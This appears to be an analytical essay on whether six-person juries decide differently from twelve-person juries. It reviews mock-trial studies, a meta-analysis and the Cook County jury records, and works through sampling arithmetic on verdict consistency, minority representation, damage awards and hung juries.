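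Diamond (1974), in *A Jury Experiment Reanalyzed*, obtained figures that Kessler had not published. Nearly 80% of the jurors favoured the defendant before deliberating, and ten of the sixteen juries began with enough votes for a verdict. In a random draw of six people from such a pool, the plaintiff's supporters would outnumber the defendant's only about 2% of the time, and in a draw of twelve even less often. Eight juries of each size would therefore usually produce no verdict for the plaintiff, whether or not size matters in closer cases. Diamond argued that such a one-sided case could hide even a large difference between the two sizes.

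The experiment was also too small. Diamond calculated that if all eight juries of six had found for the defendant, the difference would not have been statistically significant unless at least five of the eight juries of twelve had found for the plaintiff. The students had a reason to finish quickly, since they were taking part as a course requirement and could leave once they had a verdict. In a separate article, Zeisel and Diamond criticised all four of Brennan's studies, and Diamond concluded that none of them gave valid information on whether jury size affects trial outcomes.

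Michael Saks, a psychologist who later became a law professor, found a difference in mock trials, and Blackmun reported the results in *Ballew*. Juries of twelve students reached the "correct" verdict 83% of the time, and juries of six students did so 69% of the time. For former jurors, the figures were 71% and 57%.

The word "correct" is misleading here because Saks had no independent way of knowing the right verdict. He counted the most common verdict as correct. His percentages measure consistency and are best read as estimates of the match rate, with the most common verdict used in place of the population verdict.

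At a match rate of 83%, two juries of twelve would reach the same verdict at most 72% of the time. At a match rate of 69%, two juries of six would do so at most 57% of the time. For the former jurors, the limits are 59% for juries of twelve and 51% for juries of six, which is barely better than chance. These are upper limits because some of the remaining juries may have hung instead of returning the opposite verdict.

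Saks's method slightly overstates the accuracy of both jury sizes, because the juries he was scoring also determined which verdict counted as correct. A 14-point gap also takes a large experiment to establish. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 83% and 69% at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 145 juries of each size, or about 2,600 people all hearing the same trial.

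### What the combined studies found

Few researchers can recruit that many people, so it makes sense to combine experiments. In *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size*, Saks and Marti (1997) combined 17 studies that compared juries of six with juries of twelve. The studies covered 2,061 juries and about 15,000 jurors. Nine used real juries and eight used mock juries. Saks and Marti included Brennan's four studies but gave less weight to studies with poor methods.

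Smith and Saks give the results below. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if jury size had no effect. Smith and Saks describe it as the chance that the two sizes perform equally well, which is a common misreading. A small p-value is good evidence that some difference exists, but the difference may still be small.

| Outcome | Juries of twelve compared with juries of six | p-value |
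|---|---|---|
| Minority members | More likely to include at least one | below 0.0001 |
| Length of deliberation | Longer, by 44 minutes on average in real trials | below 0.05 |
| Recall of evidence | More accurate, both in discussion and afterwards | below 0.0001 |
| Hung juries | More frequent | below 0.0018 |
| Consistency of verdicts | Higher, but not significantly | 0.261 |

The strongest finding is that juries of six are less likely than juries of twelve to include minority members. It follows from the arithmetic of random sampling, and none of the studies contradicted it. Using later records from 277 civil trials in Cook County, Illinois, Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues (2026) report in *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner* that 28.1% of the juries of six had no Black member, compared with 2.1% of the juries of twelve.

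The evidence on length of deliberation is weaker. All but one of the studies found that larger juries deliberated longer, but in real trials larger juries may also get harder cases. *Time to Reflect* (Boyce, 2021), a review for the National Center for State Courts, describes an analysis by Thomas Brunell and colleagues of trials in Portland, Oregon. Juries of twelve there seemed to deliberate much longer than juries of six, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for factors such as the severity of the crime and the complexity of the case.

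In Kessler's experiment, juries of six took an average of 22 minutes and juries of twelve took 15. Diamond showed that this difference had more to do with how the jurors were divided at the start than with the size of the jury. Juries of either size that already had enough votes for a verdict finished in 7 or 8 minutes, while divided juries took 38 minutes with six members and 36 with twelve.

Only two of the 17 studies compared how accurately jurors remembered the evidence. The p-value is very small, but Saks and Marti described better recall by larger juries as only a possible effect. In 2002, Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens tested it again by putting 567 people eligible for jury service on juries of six or twelve, which watched a videotaped civil trial and then deliberated. According to Smith and Saks, the juries of twelve deliberated longer, recalled more relevant information, and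 relied less on irrelevant evidence and on statements that only expressed an evaluation. This makes the recall effect more credible, though the evidence for it still comes from only a few staged trials.

In Saks and Marti's meta-analysis, juries of twelve hung more often than juries of six in 11 of the 15 studies that allowed a comparison. *Jury Size and the Hung-Jury Paradox* (Luppi and Parisi, 2013) cites the meta-analysis as having found no significant difference, which conflicts with Saks and Marti's own summary. Zeisel found that 2.4% of juries hung in 290 criminal trials with six jurors, compared with 5% in a national sample with twelve. In an experiment by Alice Padawer-Singer and colleagues, 8.7% of mock juries of six hung, compared with 21.7% of juries of twelve. *Jury Size and Verdict Consistency* (Roper, 1980) used 110 mock juries with nearly 1,000 jurors and also found that larger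 juries hung more often, although Luppi and Parisi describe this difference as slight and not statistically significant.

The hung-jury rate in state criminal courts was 5.5% in the late 1950s, when juries of twelve were universal, and 6.2% between 1980 and 1998, after many states had allowed smaller ones. Luppi and Parisi see a paradox here, because smaller juries should hang less often, and suggest that jurors influence one another in ways that cancel the expected effect of size. But Boyce notes that only four states reduced their juries for ordinary felonies, so most felony defendants in the later period still faced twelve jurors, which may explain why the rate didn't fall. A direct comparison of courts by Paula Hannaford-Agor and colleagues also found no difference, but only three of its thirty courts were in places that used juries of six.

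### Whether verdicts become less consistent

The meta-analysis is least conclusive about consistency, the outcome that matters most for reliability. Saks and Marti counted one jury size as more consistent if more of its verdicts matched the outcome favoured overall by all the juries that heard the same trial. They could calculate this only for mock juries, because no two real juries hear the same case. The results favoured juries of twelve, but a difference of that size would appear by chance about one time in four. Smith and Saks conclude that these studies do not show that larger juries are more consistent.

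They do not show that the two sizes are equally consistent either. Experiments like Kessler's, in which nearly every jury would reach the same verdict, add juries to the total but little information about close cases.

Later experiments found clearer signs of a difference in awards of money. James Davis and colleagues reported in 1997 that damages awarded by mock juries of six varied more than those awarded by juries of twelve, and were higher on average. Horowitz and Bordens found that punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, also varied more among juries of six. Differences in consistency are easier to detect in awards than in verdicts, because two juries that both find for the plaintiff can still differ by thousands of dollars. The results may not carry over to criminal verdicts, which involve a choice between convicting and acquitting.

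In their brief for Hamed Kian, Calabresi and colleagues, who include Saks, discuss verdicts without mentioning the inconclusive result. They rely on the statistics of sampling and the spread of damage awards. The statistical argument is good, but someone who reads only the brief could easily believe that experiments have shown verdicts of guilt or liability to be less consistent with six jurors. The experiments in the meta-analysis suggest this but do not establish it.

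More recent research has not settled the question. Much of the work since 2000 that Boyce reviews consists of mathematical models, whose conclusions depend on their assumptions. Eric Helland and Yaron Raviv's model implies that jury size does not affect the chance of convicting the innocent or acquitting the guilty. Kerry King and Todd Nesbit concluded that a jury of nine that need not be unanimous would minimize the cost of errors.

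The best evidence from real courts would come from cases assigned by chance to six or twelve jurors, but Boyce describes no such study. Illinois cut its civil juries from twelve to six in 2015, which gave researchers a chance to compare verdicts before and after. Boyce cites only lawyers' impressions of how much time the change saved. Even a careful comparison of Illinois verdicts could have shown only averages, as in New Jersey.

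### More equal participation

The best-supported advantage of a smaller jury is that a larger share of its members speak. In Kessler's experiment, 46 of the 48 people on juries of six said something during deliberation, while a quarter of those on juries of twelve stayed silent. Silent jurors most often said that they did not usually say much in a group. Smith and Saks, who want the Court to reconsider *Williams*, accept that talking time is divided less evenly on larger juries and call this a "very real disadvantage".

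Diamond argued that jurors may keep quiet because someone else has already made their point, which is more likely among twelve people than among six. The jury still hears the argument in that case, but it does not learn how many members find it persuasive.

Kessler also thought that juries of six might give dissenters a better hearing. A juror in the minority made about 21% of all the comments on a jury of six, compared with 13% on a jury of twelve. Diamond pointed out that these percentages are not comparable. An equal share would be 16.7% of the comments on a jury of six and 8.3% on a jury of twelve, so dissenters spoke 1.25 times as much as an equal share on the smaller juries and 1.6 times as much on the larger ones. The dissenting side as a whole made a similar proportion of the comments at both sizes. There were too few divided juries to draw firm conclusions, but the results don't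 support the idea that a smaller jury helps dissenters.

### How much money smaller juries save

Saving money was one of the main reasons for making juries smaller. Boyce cites Thomas Munsterman's estimate that, with two alternates in each case, cutting juries from twelve to six would reduce spending on jurors' fees by about 40%, and cutting them to eight would reduce it by 29%. These figures are close to the fall in the number of people serving, from fourteen to eight (43%) or ten (29%). Researchers who compared juries of eight and twelve also found that the total days people spent on selection, trial and deliberation were about 28% lower with eight.

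The savings in court time are much less certain. Some studies found that a smaller jury shortens jury selection by a few minutes at most, while lawyers in Illinois thought it cut the time by about half. A survey across the states found that selecting a jury of six took 71 minutes longer, after allowing for other factors. A more likely explanation than jury size is that states with smaller juries also differ in how much they let lawyers question potential jurors. Deliberations may be shorter with six jurors, but the Portland study suggests that much of the apparent saving comes from smaller juries hearing easier cases.

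Smith and Saks report that Florida prosecutors filed 193,268 felony cases in 2004, of which 3,555 were non-capital cases that went to a jury. Giving each of those defendants six more jurors would have required about 21,000 more people. If each juror had cost the state $100 a day for a three-day trial, the total would have been about $6.4 million, or 2% of the $331 million budget of the state's trial courts. The state would also have had to summon more people for jury selection, so the true cost could be higher. Smaller juries therefore save the courts a modest amount, although the saving matters more to the people who would otherwise lose days of work.

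A smaller jury could also save money by hanging less often, since a hung jury can lead to a second trial. But if its verdicts were less predictable, it could raise costs by making cases harder to settle, because lawyers settle partly by guessing what a jury would do. Nobody seems to have measured whether these effects are large enough to outweigh the savings in fees.

### Why size matters only in close cases

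Both sides can cite a 1975 estimate by Richard Lempert, a law professor who has joined the briefs against juries of six. According to Blackmun's opinion in *Ballew*, Lempert's work implied that juries of six and twelve could return different verdicts in no more than 14% of cases. Most trials are clear enough that almost any jury would decide them the same way, and Kessler's was nearly that clear. On this view, reducing a jury to six leaves the verdict unchanged in at least 86% of trials, and more equal participation and lower fees might outweigh the differences in the rest.

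Blackmun replied that a small percentage of all trials is still a large number of cases, and that a jury matters most when the evidence is close. 14% of those 3,555 trials in Florida would be about 500 a year, but 14% is a maximum, and the true figure could be much lower.

The estimate also depends on the mix of cases that reach American courts, where one side's evidence is often much stronger. It is weak evidence about contested value questions, where most cases may be close.

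## How much do verdicts vary because of who is drawn?

Random drawing follows known rules, so its effect on verdicts can be calculated without staging mock trials. The simplest calculation assumes that all members hear the same case, vote independently and decide by simple majority. It works for any case, including the close ones that mock trials have seldom tested.

### The standard error

If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, the average vote equals the support share, p, and the variance of a single vote (its average squared distance from p) is p(1−p). Averaging n independent votes divides the variance by n. The result, p(1−p)/n, is the between-panel variance of the vote share, which measures how much panels' votes differ on the same case. Its square root, √(p(1−p)/n), is the standard error, or roughly how far a typical panel's vote share lies from the population's.

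When the population is evenly divided, the standard error of a panel's share is about 20 percentage points for a panel of 6, 14 for 12, 5 for 100 and 1.6 for 1,000. About two thirds of panels land within one standard error of the population's share and about 95% within two, though this is rough for small panels. The error shrinks with the square root of panel size, so doubling a jury from six to twelve cuts it by only 29%, and halving it takes four times as many people.

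The size of the population hardly matters, so twelve people are about as good a sample of a large country as of a small town. The formula assumes that each person drawn goes back into the pool and could be picked again. Katnik (1979), in *Statistical Analysis and Jury Size*, notes that this makes no significant difference when the population is much larger than the jury. Even in a town of 1,000 adults, correcting for it would shrink the standard error for a panel of twelve by only about half a percent of its value.

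A single panel's vote is also a poor guide to how close the case was. If the population is evenly divided, 55% of panels of eleven will split 7–4 or more unevenly. Someone who sees a 7–4 vote can't tell whether most people would have sided with the seven.

### Match rate and repeat agreement

In the opening example, 60% of the population supported A, and a panel of five matched the population verdict 68% of the time. That figure is the sum of the probabilities of each way A can win. A 3–2 win can happen in ten ways, depending on which three members vote for A. Each has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.0346, so the probability of a 3–2 win is 0.346. A 4–1 win can happen in five ways, with a total probability of 0.259, and a 5–0 win in one way, with a probability of 0.078. The three add up to 0.683.

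For any odd panel size n, the match rate M is the same kind of sum:

M = Σ C(n,k) pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every k from (n+1)/2 to n

Here p is the majority's share of support, k is the number of votes for the majority side, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. Even-sized panels can tie. If a coin toss breaks ties, a panel of twelve has exactly the same match rate as a panel of eleven, and a panel of six has the same rate as a panel of five.

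Two separately drawn panels agree if both match the population verdict or both differ from it. If M is the probability that one panel matches, the probability that two agree (repeat agreement) is M² + (1−M)². For the panel of five, this is 0.466 + 0.101, or 57%. The table gives both figures for other sizes and support shares.

| Panel size | 55–45: match rate | 55–45: repeat agreement | 60–40: match rate | 60–40: repeat agreement | 70–30: match rate | 70–30: repeat agreement |
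|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 52% | 68% | 57% | 84% | 73% |
| 11 | 63% | 54% | 75% | 63% | 92% | 86% |
| 25 | 69% | 58% | 85% | 74% | 98% | 97% |
| 51 | 76% | 64% | 93% | 86% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 101 | 84% | 74% | 98% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 501 | 99% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The standard error explains the pattern. At 60–40, the majority is 10 points above halfway, and a panel of 25 has a standard error of 9.8 points. The panel's verdict differs from the population's only if the panel underrepresents the majority by more than about one standard error, which happens roughly 15% of the time. At 55–45, the majority is only 5 points above halfway, and it takes a panel of 101, with a standard error of 5 points, to reach nearly the same match rate. Halving the majority's margin roughly quadruples the panel size needed to do equally well. At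 51–49, even panels of 101 match the population verdict only 58% of the time, and two such panels agree 51% of the time.

Two panels drawn from the same population agree with each other less often than each matches the population's verdict, except when the match rate is 50% or 100%. If the population splits 60–40, a panel of eleven matches its verdict about 75% of the time, but two such panels agree only 63% of the time. For two panels to agree 90% of the time, each needs a match rate of about 95%.

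Repeat agreement is easier to measure than the match rate, because a researcher can put one case to many panels but not to the whole population. If R is the repeat agreement, the match rate is ½ + ½√(2R−1). For example, if pairs of panels agree on a case 63% of the time, the match rate for that case is about 75%. The formula holds only for a single case. Applied to the average repeat agreement over easy and hard cases, it overestimates the average match rate.

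All these calculations assume that jurors decide independently, which critics of such models often question. Jeff Suzuki, a mathematician at Brooklyn College, made the same assumption when he estimated how often juries of different sizes convict. Gorski reports in *The mathematics of jury size* (2012) that Suzuki accepted that ignoring jurors' influence on each other is a problem. A misleading witness does not invalidate the figures for how often two panels agree, as long as both hear the same testimony.

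Panels agree less often when each hears a new performance of the case. Suppose a witness is convincing on some days and hesitant on others, so that the support share is 70% half the time and 50% the other half. The average is still 60%, but a panel of 101 now sides with A only 75% of the time. Two panels, each hearing its own performance, agree 63% of the time instead of 96%. Larger panels wouldn't agree more often, because the remaining variation comes from what they heard. Showing every panel the same recording, as Kessler did, removes this variation.

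### Who ends up on the panel

The same arithmetic gives the chance that a panel includes members of a minority. If the minority makes up 10% of the eligible population, each seat has a 0.9 probability of going to someone else. The chance of at least one minority member is therefore 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, for a jury of twelve and 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, for a jury of six.

If jurors are drawn at random from a population in which 10% belong to a minority, 38% of twelve-person juries and 35% of six-person juries would have exactly one minority member, while 34% and 11% would have two or more. Justice Blackmun quoted the last two figures in *Ballew v. Georgia* as the share of juries expected to have "two minority members". They are right for at least two, but only 23% of twelve-person juries and 10% of six-person juries would have exactly two.

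Katnik worked out the chance that a jury has nobody from groups of different sizes:

| Group's share of the population | Jury of twelve | Jury of six | Jury of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.2% | 53.1% | 59.0% |
| 20% | 6.9% | 26.2% | 32.8% |
| 30% | 1.4% | 11.8% | 16.8% |
| 50% | under 0.1% | 1.6% | 3.1% |

Katnik used these figures to argue that the Supreme Court had been inconsistent, since for a 10% minority, going from twelve jurors to six adds 25 points and going from six to five adds only 6. But the first step removes six jurors, at an average of about 4 points each, and the second removes just one. Going from six to five therefore adds more per juror, and it also adds more than any single earlier removal.

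A group can be defined by opinion as easily as by race. If one person in ten would notice that a witness's timeline doesn't add up, more than half of six-person juries will have nobody who would notice. This calculation doesn't cover how the other jurors would respond if someone did.

A minority's expected share of all jury seats is the same at every jury size. In their 2026 brief for Hamed Kian, Calabresi and colleagues observe that if the population is half Black and half white, halving the jury makes no difference to the numbers of Black and white jurors in the aggregate. They contrast this with less even populations, but the expected share doesn't depend on jury size there either. With a 10% minority, a hundred juries of six and fifty juries of twelve both have about 60 minority members among their 600 jurors. Those members are spread less evenly across the smaller juries, so more of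 those juries have none.

### A test in Chicago

Lawyers and trial judges remove people before the trial, so real juries are not random samples. Francis Dolan, a trial judge in Cook County, Illinois, recorded the people questioned for juries in his civil courtroom between 2001 and 2007. In *Achieving Diversity on the Jury*, Diamond, Peery and colleagues (2009) used his records of 277 trials to check whether the selection process altered the effect of jury size. The trials, most of them about minor car collisions, had 89 juries of six and 188 of twelve.

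The judge noted each person's race by sight, and his notes largely matched census figures for the postal areas where those people lived. Of the people called for questioning, 25.0% were Black and 8.1% were Hispanic. The table compares the juries with what random drawing from that pool would predict.

| Outcome | Jury size | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Black juror | 12 | 3.2% | 2.1% |
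| No Black juror | 6 | 17.8% | 28.1% |
| Two or more Black jurors | 12 | 84.2% | 82.2% |
| Two or more Black jurors | 6 | 46.6% | 41.7% |
| No Hispanic juror | 12 | 36.3% | 40.4% |
| No Hispanic juror | 6 | 60.2% | 66.3% |

According to the American Bar Foundation's *Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (2010), a summary of the research, the researchers concluded that predictions from sampling theory still hold after lawyers have made their choices. They based this on the juries with two or more Black jurors, where the predictions closely match the results. (Their own prediction for juries of six was 45.5%, about one percentage point below the formula's.) In five of the six rows, the gaps between prediction and result are small enough to be chance, which supports their conclusion.

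The exception is juries of six with no Black member. Random drawing predicts about 16 of them, but there were 25. An excess at least that large would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times. With six comparisons, one such result could still be chance, but it is unusual enough to look for a cause.

A shortage of Black people in the pool would not explain the makeup of the juries of six. For 28% of them to have no Black member, the pool would have to be about 19% Black. About 40% of the juries would then have had exactly one Black member and 32% two or more, but the actual figures were about 30% and 42%. The number of Black members varied more from jury to jury than simple random drawing predicts.

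Lawyers' peremptory challenges, which let each side remove up to five people without giving a reason, could have produced that pattern. Defence lawyers removed 25.3% of the available Black men and 21.5% of the available Black women, compared with 13.4% of other men and 15.4% of other women. Plaintiffs' lawyers removed Black people less often than others. These differences cancelled out overall, leaving the mix of the pool almost unchanged, but they needn't have cancelled out in every trial, and ten removals make a bigger difference when only six seats are to be filled. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation against the records.

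Another possibility is that the trials differed. Cases went to a jury of six unless one side asked for twelve and paid extra, so the two groups of juries may have had different lawyers and different kinds of dispute. Day-to-day variation in who was called is a less convincing explanation, because it should also have raised the number of twelve-person juries without a Black member above the prediction, and that number was slightly below it.

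Whatever the cause, the selection process did not make up for the smaller number of seats. The predicted difference between the two jury sizes was 15 points, but the actual difference was 26. At least for a community like Cook County, these juries are strong evidence against Justice White's view in *Williams* that the difference in representation was likely to be negligible "in practice".

### Awards of money

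When a panel sets an amount instead of choosing a side, a different mix of members directly changes the amount. In *Ballew*, the Supreme Court's leading opinion cited Richard Lempert's prediction that juries of twelve would reach an extreme compromise in 4% of cases and juries of six in 16%. Hans Zeisel had made the same point in *And Then There Were None* (1971). By compromise, Lempert meant a verdict between members' views, such as an averaged award in a civil trial, or a conviction on fewer counts or for a lesser offence in a criminal one.

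The opinion gives the percentages without the assumptions behind them, but a simple example produces nearly the same result. Suppose one sixth of the public would award an injured person $1,000, another sixth $2,000, and so on up to $6,000, and that each jury awards the average of its members' figures. The average award is $3,500 for juries of either size, with a standard error of $493 for a jury of twelve and $697 for a jury of six. If an award is extreme when it is more than $1,000 away from $3,500, then under a normal approximation about 4% of juries of twelve and 15% of juries of six would make extreme awards.

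The dollar amounts make little difference to how juries of six and twelve compare. An award that lies two standard errors from the average for a jury of twelve is 1.4 standard errors away for a jury of six, because the standard error grows by a factor of √2 when the jury halves. Any definition of "extreme" that covers 4% of awards from twelve-person juries will therefore cover about 15% of awards from six-person juries. The ratio is larger for rarer awards, since a definition that covers 0.3% of awards from twelve-person juries would cover more than 3% of those from six-person juries.

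The same factor of √2 gives a check on the Michigan comparison that Blackmun cited, in which the standard deviation of awards was 2.3 times as large with six jurors as with twelve. If the two sets of cases had been alike, the ratio should have been below 1.4, because some of the variation in awards comes from differences between injuries, and a larger jury does not reduce that part. Most of the gap must have another source. At about the time Michigan cut its juries to six, it also introduced a mediation board that encouraged settlements and began allowing lawyers to find out the limits of the other side's insurance. The figures are therefore poor evidence for an effect of jury size, though the arithmetic gives good reason to expect one.

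Mock trials avoid this difficulty, and awards in them varied more among juries of six. Saks (1996), in *Smaller the Jury, the Greater the Unpredictability*, considers this unpredictability the most harmful result of reducing jury size.

### How far a jury's leanings vary

Blackmun also quoted two ranges from Nagel and Neef's *Deductive Modeling to Determine an Optimum Jury Size* (1975). Kalven and Zeisel's data implied that the average juror votes to convict 67.7% of the time, and Nagel and Neef used this figure to estimate how far a jury's average would differ from it. The range was 57.9% to 77.5% for juries of twelve and 52.5% to 82.9% for juries of six, which the opinion rounds to 53% to 83%.

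These ranges cover only the middle half of juries. Nagel and Neef calculated them by multiplying √(0.677 × 0.323/(n−1)) by a figure from the t-distribution, 0.697 for twelve jurors and about 0.727 for six. Statisticians use that distribution when they must estimate the population's variance from a small sample. Here the population's share was taken as known, so the ordinary standard error is enough, and it gives .586 to .768 for twelve jurors and .548 to .806 for six. The smaller jury's range is then 41% wider, not about 50% wider as Nagel and Neef wrote.

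A smooth curve also fits juries of six badly, because six people can split only seven ways. The only split between .525 and .829 is four votes to convict and two to acquit, and with a support share of 67.7% it happens in 33% of draws, well short of half. The range for twelve covers seven, eight or nine votes to convict, which together happen in 64% of draws. Counting actual votes therefore makes juries of six look even less consistent than the published ranges do.

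Nagel and Neef's formula describes votes, although they called the quantity a propensity to convict. If every juror had the same 67.7% chance of voting to convict, no jury would lean more towards conviction than any other, but the votes would still vary as much as the formula predicts. The ranges are best read as estimates of how much the first vote would vary in a typical case. As Nagel and Neef recognised, this variation doesn't consistently favour either side. It makes both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals harder to predict.

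### Why equal averages can hide unequal spread

The average vote share, the average award and the minority's average share of seats are the same for small and large panels. Panel size changes only how much these vary from one panel to the next, so researchers who compare averages will miss its effect.

When most of the public favors one side, the share of panels that choose that side changes with panel size. This change can disappear across a set of cases that lean both ways. Suppose 60% of the public would side with the plaintiff in 50 trials and with the defendant in another 50. Plaintiffs win 50 of the 100 trials on average, whether the panels have five people or 101. But panels of five go against the public majority in about 32 trials, and panels of 101 in about two. If a second set of panels heard the same 100 trials, panels of five would reach a different verdict from the first set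 in about 43, and panels of 101 in about four.

If all 100 trials leaned towards the plaintiff, plaintiffs would win 68 before panels of five and 98 before panels of 101. Comparing win rates is least informative when the two sides win about equally often, as was roughly true of the civil trials Kalven and Zeisel studied.

Zeisel and Diamond suggested a direct test in which a jury of six and a jury of twelve would hear the same criminal trials, with only one of the two verdicts counting. Nagel and Neef objected that jurors who knew their verdict didn't count might behave differently. If the jurors didn't know, and the court chose the binding jury at random, the defendant's fate would in effect depend on chance, which they thought unconstitutional. But a court that draws one jury at random already leaves part of the outcome to chance. When 60% of the public would convict and a simple majority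 of eleven decides, a second jury drawn at random would reach the opposite verdict in more than a third of cases.

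## What changes when the panel must deliberate and agree?

The calculations in the previous section counted votes that people cast separately. But jurors talk before they decide, and an American jury must be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime. Its verdict therefore depends on how the jurors split at first and how discussion affects that split.

### From first votes to verdicts

In 1973 the psychologist James Davis proposed treating these two steps separately. Random drawing determines how often juries start from each split, such as 4–2 or 3–3. A social decision scheme then gives the chance that a jury starting from each split will convict, acquit or hang. The overall chance of a verdict is the frequency of each split times the chance of that verdict from that split, added up over all the splits.

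Some evidence on the second step comes from real juries. In the 1950s Kalven and Zeisel interviewed jurors after their trials and reconstructed the first votes of 225 twelve-person juries. According to Nagel and Neef, 69 of these were unanimous from the start. Of the other 156, 13 hung, the initial minority won in 6, and nearly all the rest followed the initial majority.

The table simplifies those results into a few rules for a six-person jury that must be unanimous. A lone dissenter always gives way. When the smaller side has at least two members, the majority wins in 85% of cases, the minority wins in 5%, and the jury hangs in 10%. The second column assumes that 60% of the public would vote to convict.

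| First vote (guilty–not guilty) | How often juries start here | Guilty | Not guilty | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 4.7% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5–1 | 18.7% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4–2 | 31.1% | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| 3–3 | 27.6% | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2–4 | 13.8% | 5% | 85% | 10% |
| 1–5 | 3.7% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0–6 | 0.4% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Under this scheme, juries of six convict 62.9% of the time, acquit 29.8% and hang 7.3%. Juries of twelve following the same rules convict 65.6%, acquit 24.6% and hang 9.8%. A hung rate of 9.8% is realistic for a close case. *The Hung Jury* (Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues) reports that juries in Kalven and Zeisel's study hung in 10% of the trials whose evidence the trial judge considered close, and in 2% of those that were both clear and easy to follow.

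Doubling a jury from six to twelve improves reliability less when jurors must deliberate and agree than when they vote separately. Two juries of six return the same verdict 48% of the time, and two juries of twelve do so 49% of the time. The chance that the two juries contradict each other falls from 38% to 32%, but most of that drop comes from more pairs having at least one hung jury.

The scheme is symmetrical, but real deliberation tends to favor acquittal. In mock trials, juries with a two-thirds majority for conviction convicted 67% of the time, while those with a two-thirds majority for acquittal acquitted 94% of the time. Hans and colleagues found a milder asymmetry in real felony trials. Juries with a strong initial majority for conviction acquitted in 11 of 89 cases, while those with a strong initial majority for acquittal convicted in 3 of 71. Juries that start evenly split don't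 show the same leniency. Half of Kalven and Zeisel's ten evenly split juries convicted, and 71% of the 24 in a later study did.

Some persuasion has also usually happened before the first vote. Only about two in ten of the jurors whom Hans and colleagues surveyed said that their jury voted right at the beginning, and four in ten said that the first vote came in the middle of deliberations or later. First-vote data therefore make discussion look less important than it is.

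Davis and his colleagues calculated that, if the majority always wins, the conviction rates of six-person and twelve-person juries can differ by at most about 8 percentage points. They concluded that an experiment would need a very large and unusually clean sample to detect this difference, which helps explain why so many mock trials found no effect of jury size.

### Why an ally matters

In *Williams*, Justice White assumed that jurors in a minority respond to the proportion of the jury against them. On that view, one juror facing five is in the same position as two facing ten. In the scheme above, however, the lone juror always gives way, while the pair sometimes holds out.

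Solomon Asch's experiments of the early 1950s support the second view. Participants compared the lengths of lines in a group whose other members secretly worked for Asch and all gave the same wrong answer. Participants with no ally often went along with the group. Two people together held out much better against a majority of any size than one person did against a majority of three. White cited Asch and three other sources for the claim about proportions, but Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues say in *Brief of Steven G. Calabresi et al. as Amici Curiae* that all four had found the opposite.

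Asch's task was artificial because the right answer was obvious and nobody gave reasons. Jurors argue about evidence that is often unclear, and a lone dissenter may change their mind because the others have a good point. But Kalven and Zeisel saw a similar pattern in real juries. In 42% of the 48 hung juries for which they had final votes, only one or two jurors were holding out. From the first votes, they inferred that such jurors needed allies at the start, even if those allies later gave way. That inference rests on just a few hung juries.

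A dissenter is less likely to be alone on a larger jury. If one sixth of the public would acquit, the typical first vote is 5–1 on a jury of six and 10–2 on a jury of twelve. A juror who favours acquittal would be the only one 40% of the time on the jury of six and 13% of the time on the jury of twelve.

Nagel and Neef suggested that a lone dissenter might find it easier to resist five people than eleven, which would offset some of this disadvantage. Asch's results count against their suggestion, because increasing the majority beyond three made little difference to how often people conformed.

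### How often juries hang

If allies help dissenters hold out, smaller juries should hang less often. In *Ballew v. Georgia*, the Supreme Court's leading opinion cited Zeisel's hung-jury rates of 5% for juries of twelve and 2.4% for juries of six. The 2.4% figure is based on only about seven hung juries, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to nearly 5%.

A calculation gives a similar answer. If jurors decide independently and each has the same small chance of disagreeing with the rest, a hung-jury rate of 5.5% to 6.2% for juries of twelve means that each juror sides with the others about 99.5% of the time. Juries of six would then hang about 2.8% to 3.1% of the time. (Luppi and Parisi print 2.1% to 2.8%, but their formula gives the higher figures.) The agreement with Zeisel is not strong support for the model, because if jurors agreed 99.5% of the time, nearly every first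 vote would be unanimous, and more than two thirds of Kalven and Zeisel's juries were divided on that vote.

Hung-jury rates vary too much between courts to show whether smaller juries hang less often. In 30 state courts in populous counties between 1996 and 1998, Hans and colleagues found rates from 0.1% in Pierce County, Washington, to 14.8% in Los Angeles. In federal criminal trials, which use twelve jurors and require unanimity, the annual rate between 1980 and 1997 was 2.1% to 3%, about as low as Zeisel's rate for juries of six. Differences in the cases, the population or prosecutors' charging decisions can evidently matter as much as halving the jury.

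Luppi and Parisi modelled how jurors' influence on one another could have kept the national rate from falling. In their model, jurors speak in turn, weighing their own view against the average of the votes already cast, and later speakers trust their own view less. A larger jury is more likely to include people who disagree, but its later speakers also hear more votes before their own. As juries grow, the chance of unanimity therefore falls at first and then, if deference increases quickly enough from one speaker to the next, rises again. The model includes no measurement of how deferential jurors are, so it shows only that this could happen.

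Deference would also make verdicts less reliable. In the extreme case, everyone copies the first speaker, so the jury never hangs, but its verdict is one person's opinion, whatever its size. If 60% of people favor one verdict, two such juries of twelve agree 52% of the time, no more often than two people drawn at random. Luppi and Parisi argue that cascades mostly lead to correct verdicts if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. But if jurors are right 60% of the time, this extreme cascade produces a unanimous wrong verdict 40% of the time, whereas twelve independent jurors would almost never all be wrong.

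States can also reduce hung juries by accepting non-unanimous verdicts. Kalven and Zeisel expected that accepting 10–2 verdicts would remove the 42% of hung juries that had only one or two holdouts. In Oregon and Louisiana, which then allowed split verdicts, juries hung about half as often as elsewhere. The two states supplied only 64 of the trials, however, so the comparison depends on about two hung juries. Hans and colleagues add that juries deliberate less thoroughly when they don't need everyone's agreement, so allowing 10–2 verdicts changes the deliberation as well as the number of votes needed.

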